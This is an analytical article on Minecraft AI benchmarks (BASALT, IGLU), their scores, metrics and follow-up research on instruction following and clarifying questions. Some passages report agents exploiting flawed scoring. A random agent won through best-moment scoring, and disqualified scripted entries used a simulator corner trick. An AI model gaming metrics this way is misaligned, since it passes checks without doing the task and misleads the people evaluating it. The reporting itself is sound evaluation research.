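To test that question, researchers would keep human values out of the Minecraft training. They would train the agent only on clearly defined objectives that require a capable player but little understanding of people, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one place. They would then check whether the agent behaves well in ways it was never trained to in Minecraft, for example whether other players on its server enjoy having it around.

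The defence of BASALT is that getting a system to do what people want is a central part of alignment, and learning from human feedback is one of the main candidate methods for it. An agent has to get information about the goal from somewhere, and when the competitions began, AI systems could not get it without some training on Minecraft. If improving how an agent learns its goal counts only as competence, it is hard to name any work on building an aligned system that would count as alignment.

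BASALT measures whether a method can convey a particular goal to an agent, while the critics want to know whether goals carry over to new situations. The competition results provide no evidence about the second question, because every team prepared its agents for the four tasks people judged them on. But the proposed alternative would have been impossible to run with the 2022 agents, because testing whether an agent respects its neighbours while building a fence shows little if the agent cannot build one.

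Another objection is that teams knew the tasks in advance, so they could write rules for them instead of building an agent that learns. The organisers answered that designers of real systems also know their task in advance. They accepted that hand-written rules might solve simple tasks, but expected writing them to take more effort than learning from demonstrations. GoUp won a four-month competition with scripts, which counts against that expectation, at least for four short tasks.

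Shah's longer-term plan would address part of the critics' concern. He suggested placing agents on public Minecraft servers, where they would follow instructions and help with other players' projects while respecting each server's customs. Those customs vary, and an agent could not practise all of them beforehand.

### Agents since 2022

Later tests on BASALT tasks have tended to drop human judges. UniTeam's members used an image classifier to decide whether their search agent had found a cave. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, published by MIT researchers in October 2026, uses fixed criteria to score Mirror, an agent that learns from videos without seeing which keys the players pressed. Both depart from BEDD's rule that people should make the final evaluation.

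Mirror has two parts. A 14-billion-parameter video planner takes the agent's latest observations as input and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, showing what a skilled player might do. A smaller network then outputs the key presses and mouse movements meant to reproduce that video in the game.

The researchers trained the planner on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft recordings and then, for each BASALT task, on the demonstration videos. The smaller network learned the controls from scratch by playing. If the plan shows the player turning left and the network presses jump, the result doesn't match the plan, but the network now has an example of what jumping looks like. As it learns what more actions look like, it can follow more of the plan, which takes it to new situations and gives it new examples. Five hours of play produced the agent that the researchers tested.

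The planner also needed help to keep to its goal, since it often gave up after repeated failures. The researchers therefore compare the planner trained on the task's demonstrations with a more general version of it, and exaggerate the difference:

prediction = general + 1.5 × (task-specific − general)

Recordings do not show the Escape key, so the researchers trained the planner to predict a grey screen when a person would have pressed it. The planner thus decides when a waterfall picture is ready.

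The test used 11 worlds for each task, with the 2022 entrants' videos taken from the earlier competition. The scores are the percentage of attempts that met the criteria:

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, trained with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
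| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four instruction-following models | 36–45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| VPT with behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People are still ahead on every task, though only narrowly on caves. Mirror is the first agent without scripts to make waterfalls that meet the criteria, but no learned agent in the test built an acceptable pen or house. If the researchers had averaged the four tasks, as BASALT did, GoUp's scripts from 2022 would have scored 45 percent and the better version of Mirror 34 percent.

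Small gaps in this table mean little. With 11 worlds, one extra success adds 9 percentage points, so the two versions of Mirror differ by only one success on caves and one on waterfalls. On caves, Mirror succeeded nine times (82 percent) and UniTeam seven times (64 percent). The waterfall result is stronger because none of the other learned agents succeeded at that task.

The researchers' account of the failures helps to distinguish a lack of skill from a misunderstanding of the goal. On tasks with several steps, KAIROS, UniTeam and the behavioural cloning agent drifted into situations unlike their training data, which is a failure of skill. GoUp sometimes placed the water and then froze underwater because its scripts had no instructions for that situation. The instruction-following models had trouble following the task descriptions, which looks more like a failure to understand the goal.

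Under the fixed criteria, GoUp's houses passed in 91 percent of attempts, close to the human rate, but the 2022 judges gave it 1.11 on that task and the human players about 2.3. A building can count as a house and still look much worse than one a person would make. On waterfalls, GoUp did better with the judges, who found that it made them nearly as often as people did. It passed only 36 percent of the time under the fixed criteria, which also required the waterfall to be in view at the end. Nobody has asked judges to compare Mirror's waterfalls with human ones, so it is unknown whether they are beautiful.

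### The 2021 idea of prompting a video model

Before the first competition, BASALT's organisers had sketched an approach that would not need demonstrations of each task. Shah called it a "GPT-3 for Minecraft", after OpenAI's 2020 language model, which people could direct to new tasks by writing a prompt. The sketch had three steps:

1. Collect YouTube videos of Minecraft with their automatic captions, and train a model to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and captions.
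2. Train an agent to take actions that lead to the predicted frames.
3. For each BASALT task, write a caption that makes the model predict someone doing that task.

VPT applied part of this idea in 2022 by learning from online videos, but it predicted actions instead of frames, and text steered it only weakly. Mirror follows the first two steps much more closely. Its planner learned from contractors' recordings, which a vision-language model had labelled with about 28 million captions, and its smaller network learned to choose actions that would produce the planned frames. For the BASALT tasks, however, the researchers skipped the third step and trained the planner on each task's demonstration videos without any text. Mirror therefore learned those goals from examples, as most of the earlier agents had.

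Mirror was tested with text prompts on simpler goals. In two new worlds, it had 30 seconds to follow each of ten instructions, such as "chop down the tree", with no task-specific training. It succeeded in 64 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent for an agent trained by behavioural cloning to follow text. Mirror chopped the tree every time but never lit a cave with torches.

Part of this success needed little skill. A version whose smaller network had learned only from random movement scored 42 percent overall and entered a cave in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for the self-taught version. The planner's captions also came from a small model, so the researchers kept to simple instructions. The four instruction-following models had to work from BASALT's task descriptions, which is closer to the organisers' third step, and none of them made a waterfall that met the criteria.

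## The IGLU competition: building toward a target the agent cannot see

Every IGLU building task had one right answer, so nobody had to judge whether a result was beautiful. The agent still had to work out what somebody wanted, using only words about shapes, colours and positions.

### One player knows, the other builds

IGLU took its setting from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, a set of 509 conversations that Anjali Narayan-Chen, Prashant Jayannavar and Julia Hockenmaier published in 2019. Forty volunteers played in pairs, with one as the Architect and the other as the Builder. The Architect saw the target structure in one window and the Builder's work in another, but could not touch the blocks. The two could communicate only by typing, because the Architect was invisible in the game and so could not point at anything.

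*Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (2022) reports that the corpus has 150 target structures of 6 to 68 blocks, averaging 23.5. An average conversation had about 31 messages, 22 or 23 of them from the Architect. The Builder made about 50 block movements, roughly twice as many as the finished structure needed, because Builders had to undo mistakes and some structures needed temporary supports. Minecraft lets a block hang in the air, but a player can only place it on the ground or against another block.

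The game showed the players no coordinates, so they had to describe places in other ways. Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *BAP v2*, give the example of an Architect who asked for "now a yellow 6", meaning blocks in the shape of the digit. When the Builder asked where the 6 should start, the Architect answered "behind the 7 from your perspective". To follow this, a Builder has to know what a 6 looks like in blocks, which earlier blocks form the 7, and which way "behind" is from where the Builder is standing. *MDC-R* (2025), which studies how players refer to things in the same corpus, points out that these descriptions develop and sometimes change as the structure grows.

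The IGLU organisers offered this corpus for practice and collected their own data through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They drew a compass on the ground of the building zone so that people could write "north" instead of "left". In the simpler procedure they adopted for 2022, a worker started from a half-finished structure, built whatever they liked for one minute, and then wrote an instruction so that somebody else could repeat it. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,136 such pairs of actions and instructions, and the instructions average 18 words. In each pair, the target is what the worker had just done, and the instruction is the worker's attempt to describe it.

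IGLU had separate tracks for writing the Architect's instructions and for asking clarifying questions. In the Builder track, the agent had to carry out instructions and could not ask about them.

### The building zone and its reward

The building zone had 11 × 11 × 9 = 1,089 cells, and the Builder carried 20 blocks of each of the six colours. If the Builder could act on any cell directly, it would have 7 × 1,089 = 7,623 possible actions at every moment, because it could place a block of any of the six colours in each cell or remove the block there. An IGLU agent also had to walk or fly to the right spot, look at the right cell and choose a colour.

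In 2021 the agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image of the game, its own position and direction, the number of blocks left, the contents of every cell in the zone, and the dialogue. The episode ended if the agent left the zone.

To compute the training reward, the simulator slid and rotated the agent's structure over the target to find the largest number of blocks that could match. The agent received +2 when an action raised this number and −2 when an action lowered it. It received −1 for placing a block that did not raise the number and +1 for removing such a block.

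Over an episode, these amounts add up to three times the change in the number of matching blocks, minus the change in the total number of blocks. An agent that places five correct blocks on empty ground earns 15 − 5 = 10. If it removes one and puts it back, it loses 2 and gains 2. The total reward therefore depends only on what stands in the zone at the end, and an agent can't accumulate it by repeating a loop, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

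The target was hidden only at test time. During training, the simulator compared every block with the target, so the reward constantly gave the learning algorithm information about it. The 2022 rules also let teams use any information in training, and the winning team gave the target itself to one part of its system. In the 2022 test, the agent had only its view of the world, a compass, the number of blocks left and the dialogue.

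Building was difficult even when the agent did not need the language instructions. For 2021 the organisers trained several baselines, each on a single structure, so an agent could learn what to build from the reward alone. Some could build only the simplest shapes, such as an L of five blocks. The better ones placed about 12 of 18 blocks correctly. One of these learned a model of the environment and trained inside it, and it needed 2 million steps of play, compared with 20 million for another.

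### 2021: a random agent with the right colours

Hybrid Intelligence, the team that won in 2021, hardly trained its agent to build. The team started with an agent that acted at random and added a classifier that read the dialogue and listed the colours mentioned. When the agent was about to switch to a random colour, it usually switched to one from this list instead. It kept a small chance of picking any colour in case the classifier had missed one.

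The second-placed team, NeuroAI, built the kind of agent the organisers probably hoped for. A language model read the dialogue and predicted the target structure as a three-dimensional grid. A second network, trained on random episodes, condensed what the agent saw. A policy took both outputs and learned to build by reinforcement learning, on an enlarged set of tasks presented in a planned order. The agent scored 0.34 on the main measure, less than the 0.365 scored by the random agent with the right colours.

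The measure, called the completion rate, was 1 minus a normalised Hamming distance, which is the number of cells in which two structures differ, divided by some maximum. Kiseleva and colleagues do not specify the maximum, which makes a large difference. Suppose the target has 20 blocks and the maximum is the zone's 1,089 cells. An agent that builds nothing differs from the target in 20 cells and scores 1 − 20/1,089, or 0.982. An agent that places 10 blocks correctly and 15 incorrectly differs in 25 cells and scores 0.977, which is lower than the score for building nothing.

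The real scores were far below 0.98, so the organisers probably divided by a smaller number. If they divided by the size of the target, building little can still be the better strategy, because a test may start from a partly built structure. If 12 of the 20 blocks are already there, an agent that builds nothing scores 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. An agent that adds four correct blocks and six wrong ones scores 1 − 10/20 = 0.5.

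The organisers identified a different bias when they planned the next competition. In 2021 they had scored each episode at its best moment instead of at its end. Kiseleva and colleagues wrote that this favoured particular kinds of behaviour, such as acting uniformly at random. An agent that places and removes blocks at random passes through many arrangements, and it was scored on the best one even if it destroyed that arrangement a second later.

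Colour was also the easiest thing to learn from the dialogue. The environment accepted a structure anywhere in the zone, so if the target contained a red block, one red block in any cell was a match. For an all-red target, an agent choosing among six colours at random picks red one time in six, while an agent that has learned the colour picks it nearly every time, even if it hasn't learned what shape the Architect wanted.

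Three human judges then compared the two agents. They read a series of instructions, watched a video of each agent's response without knowing which was which, and voted for the better one. Hybrid Intelligence received an average vote rate of 0.88, in agreement with the automatic ranking. But the judges were only choosing between two agents, so the vote does not show that either one carried out the instructions. If an instruction asks for red blocks, for example, a judge may well prefer a few red blocks in the wrong place to a multicoloured jumble.

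### 2022: a faster simulator and a new baseline

The organisers concluded that a Builder able to make any structure would need far more practice than the 2021 software allowed. That software used Malmo, a Microsoft research platform that runs the real game. For 2022 they wrote a much simpler block world in Python, which ran at 17,000 steps a second without images and 4,000 with them, compared with about 200 before. One early agent trained for a billion steps in 15 hours on a machine with a single graphics processor, which would have taken 58 days at the old speed.

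That early agent received the target as an input, so it did not have to work out what to build from language. It built one block at a time, and placed or removed the required block in almost 90 percent of attempts, but completed the whole structure in only 25 percent. Small failures accumulate, and at 90 percent per block, an agent gets 13 blocks in a row right only about a quarter of the time.

The baseline that teams received had three parts. If the Architect asks for four yellow blocks, one on top of the other, it works like this:

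1. A language model, T5, translates the dialogue into short commands: put down a first yellow block, then a yellow block one higher, two higher and three higher. A small program converts these into cells and colours.
2. Hand-written rules put the blocks in order, from bottom to top and left to right, and pass them on one at a time.
3. A policy trained by reinforcement learning moves the agent to the right spot and places that one block, using its view of the world and the compass.

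The language model handles the text, so the policy can control the agent's body without having to read. The policy's reward could also be much more exact than in 2021. In the organisers' training experiments, it was 1 for a block in the right cell, 0.25 for a block one cell away and 0.05 for a block two cells away, with a growing penalty for blocks more than three cells away. An agent earned an extra 0.5 for correctly placing a block under its own feet, which taught it to climb as it built a tower.

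### The F1 score

For 2022 the organisers replaced the completion rate with the F1 score, measured at the end of the episode. They compared the blocks the agent had added or removed with the changes the target required. Blocks that were there at the start did not count, so an agent that did nothing now scored zero.

F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's changes that are right, with recall, the share of the required changes that the agent made. Their harmonic mean simplifies to:

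F1 = 2 × matching changes / (required changes + changes made)

If the target is the tower of four yellow blocks and the agent stacks three correctly but puts the fourth on the ground beside them, precision and recall are both 3/4, and F1 is 6/8 = 0.75. If it stacks three and stops, precision is 1, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86. If it puts one block in place and three elsewhere, F1 is 2/8 = 0.25.

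A misplaced block therefore lowers a good Builder's score, but a poor Builder can still gain by guessing. Adding a block raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. That threshold is 37.5 percent at an F1 of 0.75 and 12.5 percent at an F1 of 0.25.

The organisers tested each agent twice on each of 96 tasks that the teams had not seen, and gave more weight to tasks that needed more blocks.

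| Team | Method | F1 | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | One network, from words and images to actions | 0.254 | 391 steps |
| FelipeB | Baseline with a different language model | 0.178 | 283 steps |
| Chuang | Baseline with a video-generating model | 0.156 | 294 steps |
| Baseline | T5, rules and a one-block policy | 0.150 | 281 steps |

The winner's 0.254 is about what an agent would get for a tower with one block right and three wrong.

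### How the 2022 entries worked

Happy Iglu trained a single agent, Brain Agent, to go from instructions and images to actions, rather than dividing the task as the baseline did. A language model that the team left unchanged converted the dialogue into a list of numbers, and an image network processed the view. A transformer network with a memory of earlier inputs then combined both outputs with the compass reading and the number of blocks of each colour.

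Training used two networks, a policy that chose the actions and a critic that estimated how much reward the agent could still expect. The critic is needed only during training, when its estimates are used to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. Mohanty and colleagues report that Happy Iglu gave the critic the full contents of the zone and the target structure, while the policy received neither. The team also trained the agent to reconstruct the zone's contents from memory, because it could see only part of its work at any time.

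FelipeB suspected that the baseline's language model was holding the agent back and replaced T5 with PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise text. The translations' score on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text, rose from 0.3 to 0.95, but the whole agent's F1 rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. This may mean that the language step was never the main problem, which would fit the trouble agents had in building a target they could see. But the 0.95 may also overstate how well PEGASUS translated, because the team's evaluation data included altered copies of training examples, and a command with one wrong number still shares most of its words with the correct one.

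Chuang treated the target as a short video, with the structure's height in place of time, and had a video-generating model produce all the blocks at once. The model beat T5 in the team's own tests but scored only 0.156 on the organisers' unseen tasks.

The organisers disqualified two further entries that had replaced the baseline's learned policy with a hand-written one. These policies pushed the agent into a corner of the zone and then built by a fixed sequence of movements, ignoring everything the agent saw. The agent could not read its own position during the test, but it could not leave the zone, so after enough steps toward a corner it had to be there. From there, the program could presumably count steps to any cell.

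The rules allowed hand-written agents but prohibited exploiting special properties of the simulator, and Kiseleva and colleagues classed the corner trick as such an exploit. In BASALT, KAIROS's scripts had to work from an estimated position, which drifted in open country. IGLU's walled zone removed that problem, and with it the need for the skill the Builder track was meant to test. Interpreting the Architect's words would have remained just as hard, because the corner trick only helps an agent that already has a plan.

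### People as Architects

In 2022 the organisers also let people play with the top two entries and the baseline agent. Each of the 45 participants played the Architect in two games with the same target but different agents, then picked the better agent.

| Agent | F1 | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent (Happy Iglu) | 0.254 | 17 | 13 |
| Baseline | 0.150 | 15 | 13 |
| Baseline with PEGASUS (FelipeB) | 0.178 | 13 | 19 |

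Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement between these preferences and the F1 scores, but the evidence is weak. Although Brain Agent came first on both, people preferred the plain baseline to FelipeB's version in 9 of 15 comparisons, the reverse of the F1 order. There were also too few comparisons to separate the agents. An agent no better than its rivals would win at least 17 of 30 comparisons about 29 percent of the time.

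According to the written comments, no agent finished the task or met the participants' expectations. Brain Agent placed three blue blocks as one participant requested, but they faced the wrong way. When asked to fix this, the agent began placing and destroying blocks at random. Other participants described agents that ended their turn without moving. All three agents tended to act sensibly for the first few instructions and then make mistakes.

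An F1 score would not show this pattern, because it summarises the end of one episode and not a conversation. People give very specific instructions when they correct a mistake, and the agent has to connect the correction with what it did wrong.

### What the score leaves out

The F1 score reflects only the parts of the Architect's intention that a grid can represent, which are the number of blocks, their colours and their relative positions.

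The score does not depend on where the structure stands. Before counting matches, the scoring program moves the agent's changes to the position where they fit the target best, so a perfect tower at the wrong end of the zone still scores 1. The participants did care about position, and one complained that FelipeB's agent "kept building in the middle" whatever location they gave it.

The score is too strict in other respects. If an instruction does not mention a colour and the worker happened to use red, a blue tower scores zero even though it fits the instruction.

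Researchers who work with the original corpus have the opposite difficulty with position. In *Nebula*, Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024) describe a version of F1 that requires each block to be in the exact cell. If the Architect asks for a tower "in a corner", a model that chooses a different corner from the human Builder gets no credit. They argue that such instructions limit the scores a model can reach, and that a high score would not show what the model has learned. A better measure would accept any corner unless the Architect names one, but the scorer would then have to understand the instruction, which is the ability being tested. Chaturvedi and colleagues avoided this problem by writing simple instructions for which they knew every acceptable result.

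### Instructed building since 2022

Later work on IGLU's tasks has improved on the competition's results mainly by changing how the system handles language. Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments*, kept the baseline's design of a language model followed by a one-block policy, but had the language model describe simple boxes instead of listing every block. Five red blocks in a row became one item with a starting cell, size, direction and colour. The older format needed five sets of coordinates, and one mistake could break the row. They also enlarged the training data by swapping colours and by having ChatGPT rewrite instructions for a structure rotated 180 degrees.

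On a test set of 41 instructions, with the 2022 entries run on the same set, the F1 scores were:

| Agent | On the floor | Flat | Tall | In the air | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, flying | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| New agent, walking | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Brain Agent, walking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Brain Agent scored 0.36 on this test set and 0.254 in the competition, while the old baseline dropped to 0.05, so scores from the two test sets are not comparable. The fair comparison is between the two walking agents, which scored 0.46 and 0.36. Flying adds 0.06, mostly on tall or floating structures.

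Volovikova and colleagues also scored the language model's plan before any agent tried to build it. The best plans reached an F1 of about 0.50, nearly the same as the finished structures. So by 2024 the policy was carrying out most of what the plan contained, and the remaining errors came largely from misunderstanding the instruction. Boxes had helped more than the extra data, raising the plan's score from 0.34 to 0.42 with no additional examples.

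Some general-purpose language models did better than the 2022 baseline without any training on the task. *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024) reports accuracy on IGLU's language evaluation of 37.6 percent for GPT-4 and 34.4 percent for GPT-3.5, against 27.1 percent for the baseline. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 23.9 percent, and smaller models often did not follow the required output format.

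Other researchers went back to the 509 human conversations. Their usual test stops a game at a point where the human Builder acted and has a model predict which blocks that person placed or removed. The model answers in text, so it does not have to control an avatar, but it still has to interpret interruptions and phrases like "to your left". *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation* (2024) treats the problem as code generation. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the entire conversation up to that point and got an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.20 for a 2020 model that read only the latest exchanges.

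Jayannavar and colleagues then cleaned up the test set and made the metric fairer. On the revised test, the previous best model, from the *Nebula* work, scored about 0.47, so some of its apparent weakness had come from the original test. Their own model, trained on additional computer-generated dialogues and given a fuller description of the game, scored 0.53.

They identify spatial reasoning as the main obstacle. Models trained only on the human conversations did badly on the computer-generated ones, even though these are simpler. This suggests that the models had learned patterns in the corpus without reliably understanding phrases like "left of" or "on top of". Adding the simple examples to the training data improved results on both kinds of conversation.

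The best published F1 scores in both lines of work are a little above 0.5, roughly twice the 0.254 that won in 2022, though the tests are different and in some ways easier. The models that achieved them are small or date from 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores don't show what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

Newer tests have also begun to put language models in both roles. In *CRAFT* (2026), up to three models called Directors send messages each turn, and another model, the Builder, then makes a move based on those messages. Each game lasts 20 turns, and the targets contain 21 to 25 blocks. The Directors can read their whole past conversation, but the Builder receives only the current turn's messages, so it may be unable to follow an instruction that refers to earlier turns.

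## The IGLU competition: knowing when and what to ask

The Builder cannot see the target but can ask the Architect about it. From the start, IGLU's organisers defined an interactive agent as one that follows instructions correctly, asks for clarification when needed, and quickly adapts the skills it has learned. But in the competition's two years, no track required an agent to ask a question and then use the answer.

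### The 2021 plan

The organisers first planned for both a "silent" Builder, which only follows instructions, and an "interactive" one, which can also question the Architect. Kiseleva and colleagues judged the interactive version too difficult and left it for later competitions, so the 2021 teams built only silent agents. In the 47 complete games that the organisers collected between people, 126 of the 871 messages, or about 14 percent, were clarifying questions from Builders.

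In 2021, teams could also enter an Architect track, where their program had to write the Architect's next message. The program received the target structure, the blocks already in place and the conversation so far, and had to give instructions, correct mistakes and answer the Builder's questions. The organisers scored each message by its word overlap with what the human Architect had written at the same point in a recorded game. They counted matching colour words and position words separately.

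No team beat the better of the two baselines, which scored 15.7 out of 100 for overlap of single words and 2.9 for overlap of phrases of up to four words. Fewer than one in ten of its position words matched the human's. These scores depend on wording, not on whether a Builder could follow the message. "Put a red block on top" and "add another red one above that" give the same instruction in mostly different words. For 2022 the organisers replaced the Architect track with one about clarifying questions.

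### Collecting the questions

The 2021 games took a median of 59 minutes each. For 2022 the organisers instead collected single instructions, which workers wrote after building for a minute, and used them in both tracks. *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes how the questions were collected. A second worker read each instruction and either carried it out or marked it unclear and wrote a question. Anyone who marked an instruction unclear without asking a question got a warning, and the organisers discarded the answer.

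The second workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions unclear, or 13 percent. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, sort most of their questions into four groups:

| What was missing | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally" | "Which color blocks?" |
| Place or direction | "break three blue blocks and place two green ones" | "Where do I place two green ones?" |
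| Number | "Built yellow blocks across the north" | "How many yellow blocks should be built?" |
| Which blocks to change | "Destroy 2 purple blocks", then build three green ones | "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?" |

A clear instruction leaves none of these details open. Kiseleva and colleagues illustrate the baseline Builder with the instruction "stack four yellow blocks, one atop the other", which gives the colour, number and arrangement. It doesn't say where the tower should stand, but IGLU's score for Builders ignored position.

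Whether an instruction is clear also depends on what is already in the building zone. One worker told the Builder to destroy "the 3 stacked red blocks on the east side". That would be clear in most worlds, but this stack had four red blocks, so the second worker asked which three. A program that reads only the text cannot detect this ambiguity.

Whether an instruction is clear also depends on the reader. Mohanty and colleagues report that when three people reassessed 100 of the instructions, their agreement about which were clear was only "fair" on a standard scale. Each label in the dataset records one worker's decision, and another worker might have decided differently. This limits how well any program can predict the labels.

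### When to ask

In the first of the 2022 track's two subtasks, a program read an instruction and the state of the building zone, then decided whether the instruction needed a clarifying question.

The organisers computed the F1 score separately for the clear and the unclear instructions and averaged the two. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because most instructions are clear. The test portion of the released data has 1,293 instructions, of which 164 are unclear. A program that labels every instruction clear is right 87 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0.93 on the clear instructions and zero on the unclear ones, averaging 0.47.

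The baseline was BERT, a language model that the organisers trained further on the instructions. It scored 0.732, and the best team scored 0.766. A program that marked 164 of the 1,293 test instructions as unclear would score 0.766 if it were right about 97 of them and 0.732 if it were right about 87. The best team's lead therefore amounts to about ten more correctly marked instructions, and a program at its level would still miss roughly four in ten of the unclear ones.

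Most of the leading teams improved on BERT by giving the model information about the blocks already in place. The simplest way was to describe the blocks in text. A short program wrote sentences such as "There are 4 levels. There are 15 different blocks", followed by the number of blocks of each colour on each level, and put them before the instruction. This alone raised BERT's score from 0.732 to 0.761. The description doesn't include the blocks' positions within each level, so it can't help with an instruction about "the rightmost block".

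In *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions*, Shi, Ramos and colleagues (2023) gave their model that missing information. One part of the network read the dialogue, another read the contents of all 1,089 cells, and the two exchanged information at several stages. The model scored 0.757, slightly below the text-description approach. The training data contained only 892 unclear examples, which may have made it hard for the model to use the richer view of the world.

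### What to ask

The second subtask dealt with instructions already known to be unclear. Kiseleva and colleagues had planned for programs to write their own questions, which the organisers would compare with the human ones. They changed the task to ranking a pool of questions that workers had written, with the most suitable first. Mohanty and colleagues explain that ranking is easier to evaluate, since an unclear instruction may have several good questions.

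The measure was mean reciprocal rank. For each instruction, the program scores 1 if it ranks the right question first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and zero if the question falls outside the top 20. The final score is the average over all instructions. If the right question comes first for one instruction, fourth for another and twenty-fifth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. Changes near the top of the ranking matter most, since moving a question from second place to first adds 0.5 for that instruction, while moving it from twentieth to tenth adds only 0.05.

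The baseline here was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a question by the words it shares with the instruction and gives rare words more weight.

| Team | When to ask (F1) | What to ask (mean reciprocal rank) |
|---|---|---|
| craftsmanfly | 0.751 | 0.596 |
| try1try | 0.766 | 0.592 |
| FelipeB | 0.761 | 0.550 |
| Baseline | 0.732 | 0.341 |

A program would score about 0.6 if it ranked the right question first for half of the instructions and fifth for the rest. The team craftsmanfly won although it had the lowest F1 of the three, because the organisers grouped the F1 scores into bands and used the ranking score to order teams within each band. All three teams were in the band from 0.75 to 0.85. Shi and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard with seven teams between 0.751 and 0.766, so many teams probably stopped working on the first subtask once they passed 0.75.

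The method that reached 0.596 also used a language model similar to BERT, and Mohanty and colleagues describe how its designers prepared it:

1. They first trained the model on related Minecraft dialogues, so that it learned the vocabulary of building.
2. They wrote part of the block world as text and attached it to each instruction. They described only one colour of block, chosen at random, to avoid repeating the same information and to help the model cope with new worlds.
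3. They enlarged the data with altered copies, in which they replaced words with synonyms or inserted, swapped and deleted words at random.
4. They paired each unclear instruction with its real question and with several wrong ones, and trained the model to score the real one highest.

They also disturbed the model's inputs slightly during training to keep it from memorising the small dataset.

Shi and colleagues had much less success with language models. The models they tried, which others had already trained to rank web pages, scored between 0.22 and 0.31, below BM25 alone. Their best result, 0.388, came from BM25 with one extra rule. Among questions that shared no words with the instruction, they ranked shorter ones higher, on the theory that a short question such as "What color?" suits many instructions.

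Another trick was to remove any question that mentioned blue if blue appeared in neither the instruction nor the building zone. Rules like this work because a worker wrote each question in the pool about one particular instruction, and the wording often shows which one. The question about the stack of four red blocks repeats most of the instruction it came from, so a program can match the two without working out that the number of blocks is the problem. To that extent, the ranking scores overstate how well the programs identified what was missing.

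They may also understate it, because the organisers accepted only one question per instruction as correct. If an instruction leaves out both the colour and the place, and the worker happened to ask about colour, a question about place counts as a mistake. So does a differently worded question about colour that somebody wrote for another instruction. The organisers had turned to ranking partly because an instruction may have several good questions, but ranking with only one accepted answer has the same problem.

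### Questions without answers

Kiseleva and colleagues hoped to combine the winning entries of both tracks into one system that would decide whether to ask a question, choose one, and pass the original instruction and its clarification to a Builder. The 2022 competition did not do this. Data collection ended when the second worker wrote a question, so the first worker never answered it. The Builder track gave agents instructions but no way to ask about them. The competition therefore could not measure how much a question helps.

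Asking could raise a Builder's score considerably. For example, a Builder might be told to place four blocks east of the highest one, with no colour given. If it puts all four in the right cells but picks one of the six colours at random, it has a one in six chance of getting the colour right, so its expected F1 is about 0.17. If it asks for the colour and gets an answer, it scores 1.

Asking also takes up the person's time, which the F1 score for the first subtask ignores. If repairing a wrong guess takes the person 60 seconds and answering a question takes 10, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above one in six. If repairs take only 15 seconds, it should ask only when that chance is above two in three. The IGLU labels gave each instruction one right decision, regardless of how long a mistake would take to repair.

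### Builders that ask

*Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, published in the months before the 2022 competition, tried to combine asking with building. It labelled every Builder message in the 509 human conversations of the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, and found 914 questions about an instruction, 252 about the task as a whole ("What are we building?") and 1,021 that checked finished work ("Is this the cross you wanted?"). It then trained a model to predict whether the human Builder would next build, ask for clarification or say something else.

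The model agreed with the human in 94 percent of the cases where the human built, but in only 64 percent of the 163 cases where the human asked a question. When the same model also had to choose the blocks, it performed worse at building, and its F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.28.

In this experiment, as in IGLU, a question received no reply. Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, added the reply. Their Builder works entirely in text, reading a description of the block world and writing out the positions of the blocks it would place. It decides whether to ask as follows:

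1. The Builder reads the instruction and makes a first attempt.
2. A separate model makes a simpler guess, such as how many blocks the instruction calls for or which region they belong in.
3. The Builder tries again with this guess added to the instruction as a hint.
4. If the number of blocks in its answer changes by more than a set amount, the program treats the instruction as confusing and asks about that point, for example "What quadrant should the block be placed in?"
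5. The Architect's answer goes into the instruction, and the Builder makes its final attempt.

Mehta and colleagues report that such help improved the Builder's performance. But they used a program to simulate the Architect, filling in prepared sentences with the correct block positions, so its answers were always true and relevant, which a person's may not be. The method also detects unstable answers from the Builder rather than ambiguous instructions, so a Builder that is confidently wrong will not ask. None of the four kinds of help concerns colour, although colour was one of the main things IGLU's workers asked about.

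### When people ask and when language models ask

Both the IGLU labels and the earlier study treat a human question as the sign that an instruction needed one. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, tested how often ambiguous references and requests for clarification occur together. They used 100 conversations from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus in which Madge and others had already marked ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the same thing" when the phrase could mean two things. They compared these with the players' clarification requests, which another group had labelled, and found only one ambiguous reference close to such a request.

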